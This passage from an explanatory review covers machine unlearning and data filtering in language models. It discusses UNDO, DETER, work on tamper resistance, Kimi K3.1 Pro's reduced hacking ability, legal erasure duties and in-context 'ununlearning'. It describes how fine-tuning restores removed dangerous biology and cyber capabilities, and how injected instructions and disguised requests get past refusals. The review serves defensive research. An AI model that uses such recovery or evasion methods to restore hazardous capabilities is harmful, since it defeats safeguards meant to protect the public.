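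Developers don't normally have a teacher trained on perfectly filtered data, so the experiments used an unlearned model instead, made with gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. New models distilled from these teachers relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than the teachers did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The benefit was smaller when the teacher had kept too much of the unwanted ability or lost too much of its other abilities.

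Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues looked for something in between. Their method, *UNDO*, unlearns the subject, damages a copy of the unlearned model, and then repairs the copy by training it to imitate the undamaged one. The damage follows the formula

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where *N* is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.20, or about 0.21. Higher values of α made the forgetting last longer and the repair take longer. The noise mattered less, and simply shrinking the weights could also work.

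At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. It also needed labels for only about 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, because the repair uses unlabelled text. This is its clearest advantage over filtering, which requires a decision about every document.

These figures come from the language and arithmetic tests, and the language test used models of about 100 million parameters. The result on dangerous knowledge is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion parameters, shrinking its weights by a quarter and adding no noise. The model relearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material more slowly than after unlearning alone, but its MMLU score was 4.88 per cent lower, and other methods offered a similar balance between durability and general knowledge. They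 attribute the weaker result to the short repair, which used text amounting to only 0.015 per cent of Gemma's original training data. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a longer repair.

### DETER: unlearning during pretraining

Filtering leaves a model untrained on a subject without actively pushing it away from that subject. The deleted documents could supply that push. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use them for gradient ascent, the simplest form of direct unlearning, while pretraining is still going on:

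1. A classifier ranks the documents in a corpus of educational web pages by medical content. The developer removes the highest-ranked ones, up to 20 per cent of all tokens.
2. The most medical of the removed documents, amounting to 5 per cent of the corpus, become the forget set.
3. The model trains on the remaining text. After every 50 ordinary steps, the program takes one step that makes the forget set less likely.
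4. The program keeps separate running averages of past gradients for the two kinds of step, so that neither distorts the other.

Glarou and Jaggi trained models of four sizes and compared DETER with document filtering, token filtering, and document filtering followed by RMU. They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical research articles, until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

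| Parameters (millions) | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, DETER needed about 20 times as many tokens as document filtering and nearly 14 times as many as RMU. Its lead over the other methods grew with model size, while RMU's small advantage over filtering stayed about the same.

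The losses before fine-tuning show that this resistance depends little on how incapable a model first appears. The figures are for the largest models, relative to the unfiltered one, and a higher loss means worse predictions.

| Method | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 |
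| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

RMU damaged medical knowledge the most, but fine-tuning reversed its effect far sooner than it reversed DETER's. DETER also damaged biology knowledge less than RMU or token filtering did.

A test of the separate running averages gave a more extreme example. In a 113-million-parameter model, the loss on medical text rose by 11.0 with shared averages and by 0.5 with separate ones. For biology, the increases were 25.6 and 0.6. But nearly all the extra medical loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the model with shared averages needed no more tokens than the one with separate averages to catch up with the unfiltered model.

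Gradient ascent works surprisingly well here, given that it tends to wreck a finished model. Glarou and Jaggi compared it with six other objectives, including some that specify what the model should predict instead, and it gave the best balance of resistance to relearning and general ability. They suggest that ordinary pretraining between the forgetting steps keeps repairing the rest of the model. Starting those steps later, after 60 per cent of pretraining, made relearning even slower but did more harm to the model's knowledge of biology. In the 521-million-parameter model, starting them at the beginning of pretraining gave about 85 per cent as much resistance as starting late.

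DETER still works best with filtering. In the smallest model, it slowed relearning even without filtering, but adding filtering preserved general ability much better. The researchers expect filtering to matter more in larger models, which might have enough capacity both to learn medicine from the unfiltered text and to suppress that knowledge.

None of the methods prevented recovery, and recovery took little data. Even the 2.09 million tokens that DETER required are only 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining data. When Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning to 0.08 per cent, the DETER model was still worse at medical questions than the document-filtered one, but no longer worse than the token-filtered one. They pretrained each model only once, and they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The trend with model size is the most promising part of the result, but it is based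 on four models, the largest with about a billion parameters.

### Why the token counts differ so much

These studies appear to disagree about how durable filtering is. Shilov and colleagues needed 85 million biology tokens to undo document filtering in a model with 254 million parameters. Glarou and Jaggi needed 120,000 medical tokens, about 700 times fewer, for a model of nearly the same size.

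Most of the difference probably comes from the target each study set for its filtered models. Shilov and colleagues tested their models on Wikipedia articles, and the filtered models had to match an unfiltered model that had trained on thousands of similar articles. Glarou and Jaggi tested on research articles, but their unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages. A filtered model that trains on PubMed learns the style of research articles as well as some medicine, and the style alone may lower its loss much of the way to the unfiltered model's. *Deep Ignorance* used neither target, since it measured answers to questions.

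Comparisons within each study are more reliable, because each study tested every method the same way. In the three studies that applied RMU or representation rerouting to an unfiltered model, filtering out whole documents lasted longer than those methods, by between 1.5 times as many tokens and more than ten times as many training steps. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model trained on filtered text, and the combination lasted slightly longer than filtering alone.

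### Missing knowledge and slow learning

Until recently, researchers mostly explained this durability by saying that a filtered model has nothing to revive. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that missing information doesn't guarantee slow learning, because how fast a model learns depends on how its weights are arranged as well as what it knows.

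Two models can give identical outputs but differ in how easily they learn a task. Suppose a model multiplies its input, which is always 1 or −1, by two weights *a* and *b*, and has to learn to return the input unchanged. The output is always zero if *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, and also if both weights are 0, so in neither case does it give any information about the right answer. But the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the model that starts with *b* at 1 can learn the task in a single step of size 1, while the model that starts with both weights at 0 never learns it.

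This matters for the strict definition of removal that Deeb and Roger used, under which the unlearned weights contain no information about the forgotten answer. Rosati and colleagues prove that a model can meet such a condition and still learn the answer in one step. A filtered model may also have learned related skills from harmless text, and those skills can help it learn the removed material faster.

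Rosati and colleagues then tested the *Deep Ignorance* models. They changed the models' weights in ways that leave every output the same but alter how the models respond to training, then fine-tuned them on some of WMDP's biology questions for 293 updates. The table shows average accuracy over three runs, in per cent, on the training questions and on held-out questions.

| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions |
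|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, altered to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, altered to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |

The altered filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions. The last row is equally hard to reconcile with the usual explanation. After a change that removed nothing, an unfiltered model trained on all the hazardous biology looked about as resistant as a filtered one.

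Rosati and colleagues' results don't support the strong conclusion in their introduction that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the weights were arranged, and that filtering may add little or no resistance. Accuracy on the training questions mainly measures how well a model has learned the answers it was given. The held-out questions are a better test of knowledge, and on those the altered filtered model remained six points behind, so the change closed about three fifths of the original 14.7-point gap. With only three runs per model, the size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

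The comparison also favours the filtered model, because it compares an altered model with an unaltered one. Someone who can speed up one model might be able to speed up the other. Picking the longest answer works well on the full set of WMDP questions, so some of the held-out accuracy may reflect patterns in the answers. The 293 updates are also far fewer than the 10,000 steps in the original study.

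The paper's closing discussion is more careful. It limits the conclusion to these runs and says that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attacker down. The paper still makes a sound objection to treating missing information as a guarantee and to testing a defence on only one arrangement of the weights. This objection also applies to unlearning. In one pair of runs on a small language model, a change to the weights that didn't affect the outputs reduced the number of steps needed to recover an unlearned task from 280 to 25.

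The experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests the same, since their two imitators had nearly identical outputs but learned Korean at very different speeds. Distillation may be durable partly because the new weights are slow to learn the subject, and not only because what the old weights held is lost. The same could be true of DETER, and Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether their models contain less medical knowledge or only organise it differently.

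### A released model: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers have begun to apply the idea to large models. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the company's most capable open-weight model, in the three-trillion-parameter class, which makes it more than 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

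Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0 per cent, while a similar version trained without these measures scored 90.5 per cent. The failure rate doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released model still succeeded at about four tasks in five and outperformed its predecessor.

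This filtering differs from the kind O'Brien and colleagues tested. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed the material from mid-training, a phase between pretraining and fine-tuning, and from its tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that the model shares its base with the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. The new model would therefore start with whatever that base learned about hacking in pretraining.

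The subject is also harder to separate than medicine or virology. Moonshot wanted to keep general programming skill, and a model that understands code well can find many flaws without being taught them. That may be why the score fell by less than ten points.

A drop in a test score doesn't show how long the reduction will last, either. Finding out would require fine-tuning both versions on the same material and comparing how quickly they improve. Outsiders can fine-tune only the version that Moonshot released, so the company is in the best position to run the comparison.

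## When is unlearning useful if fine-tuning can undo it?

Fine-tuning undoes unlearning only if someone can fine-tune the model. Some companies offer a model only through a website or API, others will also fine-tune it on data that customers send in, and others publish the weights. The value of unlearning also depends on its purpose, because meeting a duty to erase someone's data requires something different from keeping criminals from getting dangerous help.

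### When users can only send prompts

If a company keeps a model's weights secret and offers no fine-tuning, outsiders can't retrain the model unless they steal the weights. They have to rely on prompts, and Che and colleagues found that prompts usually recover less of the unlearned capability than fine-tuning does.

Such a company usually has other defences, but each can fail. In *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, Siddiqui and colleagues point out that classifiers make statistical errors and that people can override a model's standing instructions by slipping new ones into the text it reads. Refusal training fails when someone disguises a harmful request as a harmless one. Unlearning limits how well the model can answer a request that gets past these defences.

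Suppose refusals and classifiers together let through 2 of every 100 harmful requests, and the unlearned model can answer only a quarter of the questions the original could. If the defences fail independently, the share of harmful requests that get a useful answer falls from 2 to 0.5 per cent. But they may not, because a person skilled enough to disguise a request may also know enough to supply some of what the model has lost.

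The company can also undo the unlearning by accident. Developers keep training their models after release, and an update meant to improve something else could bring back the removed knowledge. The company therefore has to repeat its recovery tests after every round of training, even if no customer ever modifies the weights.

Removing dangerous knowledge can weaken other safeguards too. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without knowledge of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid similar flaws in new situations. A classifier that blocks a subject also has to recognise it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a filter for pictures of Spiderman, which developers would probably have to train on such pictures. A company that removes a subject from its main model may therefore still need knowledge of it in another part of the system.

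### When customers can fine-tune the model

When a company offers fine-tuning through an interface, the customer chooses the training data, but the company runs the training and keeps the weights. The customer's fine-tuning can restore an unlearned capability or erode refusals, whether by accident or on purpose. Classifiers that check requests and answers are separate from the model, so fine-tuning doesn't change them.

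McKinney and colleagues tested this setting with K-FADE, their second-order unlearning method, which had cut the Zephyr model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64 to 30 per cent. They fine-tuned the unlearned model for 200 steps on general Wikipedia text, harmless biology papers or a small part of the forget set, and nearly all of the lost accuracy returned. With RMU and ELM, even the Wikipedia text restored accuracy to its original level. K-FADE's unlearning was more robust to that text, but training on related documents undid it.

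A company could inspect its customers' data and reject anything about dangerous biology, but the Wikipedia result shows why that isn't enough. McKinney and colleagues propose a second measure, which is to save the change that unlearning made to the weights and add it to the model again after the customer's training:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{original}})$$

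Suppose unlearning lowered a weight from 0.50 to 0.46, and the customer's training then raised it to 0.52. The company subtracts 0.04 again and gets 0.48. This takes one subtraction per weight and no further training.

Adding the K-FADE update again lowered biology accuracy, even in models that had trained on part of the forget set. Reapplying the RMU and ELM updates worked much less well. McKinney and colleagues plot the resulting accuracies but don't give the numbers. They describe the result as recovering some of the unlearning, so we can't assume that accuracy fell all the way back to 30 per cent.

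The researchers also didn't measure whether the model kept what it had learned from the customer's training after they added the update. They measured only its biology accuracy. A customer training a model for vaccine research would want some of the knowledge that the update removes. Longer training could move the weights so far that an update computed for the original model no longer works. The researchers also didn't test a customer who expects the company to add the update and chooses training data to counteract it.

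Even so, this is a practical use for a method that fine-tuning can reverse, because the company can cheaply repeat the unlearning after the customer's training and before anyone uses the new model. It can then test the model for the forbidden capability and withhold the model if the capability remains.

### When the weights are public

Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can retrain the model, and nobody can make them add an unlearning update afterwards. Bogen and colleagues note that an open-weight model can't include its own filters. Businesses that build products on the model have to add their own, and a person who wants the dangerous capability will leave them out.

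That leaves the developer with only protections inside the model. Fine-tuning can undo both refusals and unlearning, so Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that controlling the training data is the most robust defence for open-weight models.

Unlearning is still useful when people run the published model without fine-tuning it. If a business downloads the model for a customer-service assistant, the assistant is less likely to explain dangerous biology, and customers can't fine-tune it to undo the unlearning because they can only send prompts. But if the business fine-tunes the model on its own documents, it may restore the knowledge without noticing, and it is less likely than the original developer to test for that.

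Also, only one person has to retrain the model. Someone who restores the capability can publish the new weights, and everybody else can then use them without knowing how to fine-tune anything. A defence that would stop 99 out of 100 attackers of a company's private model may achieve much less when the weights are public, because the remaining attacker can share the result with the other 99.

Unlearning after a model is published also can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. Ren and colleagues note that European data-protection law requires a company that has made personal data public to take reasonable steps to tell others who process the data about a request for erasure. A developer could announce a new version of the model but couldn't erase the old one from other people's computers.

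### Does suppression meet a legal duty?

Whether hiding information is enough depends on what the law protects. If a statute explicitly requires a company to remove data from its training set, Bogen and colleagues expect that methods that don't guarantee removal would probably not suffice. That would rule out most direct unlearning methods for language models, even methods that do well on recovery tests.

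Suppose a company trained a model on a woman's medical records without her consent. Stopping the model from repeating the records wouldn't make the original use lawful. Retraining without them might satisfy her request, even if the model could still infer her illness from other patients' records. Bogen and colleagues suggest that such inferences may be acceptable when a company had proper consent for all the data behind them. Other rules may still apply. California's privacy regulators, for example, treat inferred information as personal information when a business uses it to build a profile of someone.

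In other cases, courts have accepted suppression. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on requests to remove links from Google's search results. Google had to stop showing the links to people in the European Union who searched for the requester's name, but it didn't necessarily have to delete the information from its underlying storage. Preventing people from reaching the links through such a search, or at least seriously discouraging them, was enough.

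The case concerned a search engine, so it doesn't settle how a court would rule on a language model. Bogen and colleagues think that suppressing a model's outputs resembles this kind of remedy, and that a court would probably ask whether the company had made a reasonable effort. Testers could then try to extract the information and report how difficult it was. By that standard, an unlearning method might be adequate for a model that people can only prompt but not for one that anyone can retrain.

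Legal deadlines make suppression attractive because no developer could realistically retrain a very large model for every deletion request. California gives businesses 45 days to respond to a request, which can be extended to 90. Some laws make exceptions where deletion would take disproportionate effort. Barez and colleagues describe a deeper mismatch, which is that the law treats data as either deleted or not, while tests of a model can only indicate how likely it is that the information is gone.

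Suppression can conflict with erasure. If a man asks a company to delete his telephone number, a filter that stops the model from revealing it may need a stored copy to compare with each answer. The company would then still hold the number.

Under American copyright law, what matters is often what a model produces, so suppression comes closer to achieving the goal. But it is hard to decide which outputs to suppress, because courts ask whether a new work is "substantially similar" to a protected one, and no formula can settle that. A parody may be lawful even though it resembles the original, and current unlearning methods can't tell it from an unlawful copy. A method that stops a model from drawing anything like Mickey Mouse might also stop it from drawing other cartoon mice.

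Bogen and colleagues therefore advise judges and regulators to define what counts as a reasonable best effort. A company might have to remove the specific data and suppress related outputs, but it might avoid a large fine if the model still produced something similar. This is only a proposal, so a company can't yet rely on it as a defence.

### Is a higher cost of misuse enough?

The aim of removing a dangerous capability is to reduce harm, and there is usually no particular document that the developer has a duty to erase, so an imperfect barrier can be worth having. Siddiqui and colleagues make this argument in reply to an objection they call the "Futility of Removal". The objection is that knowledge in a large model is so spread out and interconnected that a developer can't remove a dangerous capability without damaging the model's general reasoning.

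Bogen and colleagues give the objection some support by comparing language models to personal computers. The computer scientist Ed Felten coined the phrase "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer" for the belief that engineers could build a machine that does everything except one forbidden thing. A toaster can't help anyone design a weapon, but it has few uses besides making toast. A language model is useful because people can adapt it to tasks its developers never thought of, and some of those tasks will be harmful.

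Siddiqui and colleagues accept that perfect removal is difficult, but argue that making a capability harder to obtain is valuable in itself because most realistic attackers have limited resources. A defence that fails against someone with unlimited money, the model's weights and its training data may still stop nearly everyone else.

This reply is convincing for a model that people can only prompt, because an attacker may have to search for a long time for a prompt that works. It is weaker when the weights are public. If a few hundred training steps restore the capability, unlearning barely slows anyone who can fine-tune a model, so it mainly stops people who can't. To matter much, unlearning has to add a lot of work for the attacker, and existing direct unlearning methods haven't reliably done that.

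The reply also depends on what legitimate users lose. K-FADE barely lowered Zephyr's score on MMLU, which suggests that the objection is exaggerated. But McKinney and colleagues also looked at the ordinary instructions on which unlearning had changed the model's answers most:

| Method | Instruction | Reply after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| K-FADE | Describe how a virus enters a host cell | Repeated fragments of words and brackets |
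| RMU | Summarise a passage about smallpox | A string of meaningless letters and symbols |
| ELM | Find where a short computer program starts | A "fun fact" about an astronomer |

These replies show the kinds of tasks that unlearning can make a model worse at, but not how often such failures happen, because they are some of the worst replies to 30,000 instructions. The first question belongs in an ordinary biology course. In the second case, the model couldn't summarise a harmless text that the user had supplied in full. The third model had unlearned hazardous knowledge of cybersecurity as well as biology, and it became worse at reading simple programs.

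So the objection seems wrong about general reasoning, at least for a model of this size, but partly right about subjects close to the forbidden one. A company that serves mostly lawyers might accept the loss in those subjects. For a company that serves hospitals or programmers, the loss could be a good reason to keep the knowledge in the model and control who has access to it.

### What perfect removal would leave

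Some problems would remain even if a developer could remove knowledge completely. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes one that arises from *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to pick up a new task or idea from its prompt.

They use a harmless example in which a model knows that an animal with certain ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, that a big striped cat is a tiger, and that a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. The developer forbids any reasoning about tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model still knows what cats and stripes are, because it needs those concepts for other subjects. A user can therefore describe a big striped cat, give it any name and ask questions about it. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "big" or "striped" as well, and the model would no longer understand zebras.

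In symbols, if *M* is the original model, $M_u$ the unlearned one and *X* a set of questions about the forbidden subject, then

$$M(X) \approx M_u(\text{explanation} + X)$$

With a suitable explanation in the prompt, the unlearned model answers about as well as the original. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". The same happens with a model that never trained on the forbidden subject, so better unlearning methods can't prevent it.

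*UnUnlearning* makes its argument without experiments, but *Deep Ignorance* supports it. The filtered models in that paper answered biology questions well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The argument doesn't show how much information a user has to supply. One sentence is enough to define a tiger, but a specialist skill might take hundreds of pages, and a person who could choose the right pages would already know a good deal about the subject. Removal still helps against people who don't know what information to supply.

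Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer needs to filter prompts and answers even after exact unlearning. They don't expect filters to be perfect either, because a person can divide a forbidden task into questions that each look harmless. A refusal can also help an attacker by revealing which questions lead to something dangerous. And if the weights are public, the developer can't impose a filter.

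A model may also rebuild a capability without much help from the user. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge. A model that has unlearned how a software attack works might reconstruct it from basic programming concepts. It could then fail a test on the unlearned facts and still carry out the task.

They recommend that researchers test for this kind of reconstruction directly. Their paper surveys open problems and doesn't measure how often reconstruction happens, so the size of the risk is unknown. The risk probably grows as models get better at reasoning, since they can derive more from the same facts. If so, removing a list of facts would protect less in the most capable models, which are the ones developers worry about most.

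Finally, how dangerous an answer is depends partly on who reads it. Bogen and colleagues imagine someone who already has most of the information needed to make a toxic substance and asks about one ordinary chemical reaction. Giving a student the same answer would be harmless. Unlearning can't account for what a person already knows or intends. Access control can to some extent, but only while the weights stay private.

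### Do developers use direct unlearning?

There is little public evidence that developers use direct unlearning in commercial models. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum still considered the technique exploratory, and Ren and colleagues wrote that the scale of language models and the need to handle repeated requests were holding back wider use.

Ren and colleagues also sketch how a public unlearning service could work. A user who suspects that a company trained a model on their data would send a request, and the company would unlearn the data and release an updated model. The company would have to process a stream of such requests without gradually ruining the model, and show each user that the unlearning had worked, but neither problem has a satisfactory solution yet.

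The February 2026 paper by Siddiqui and colleagues describes classifiers on requests and answers as a standard part of commercial systems, citing documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and calls standing instructions essential to every deployment of a leading model. Its discussion of unlearning cites research papers and names no commercial product. This adds to the evidence that no product uses unlearning, but only weakly, because a company could use it without announcing it.

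Researchers, however, have released many unlearned models. For instance, McKinney and colleagues compared K-FADE with versions of Zephyr that the RMU and ELM teams had released. These releases let others test the methods, but they don't show that a developer would trust unlearning in a product. When Moonshot AI wanted to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights in 2026, it reportedly removed hacking material from part of the training instead.
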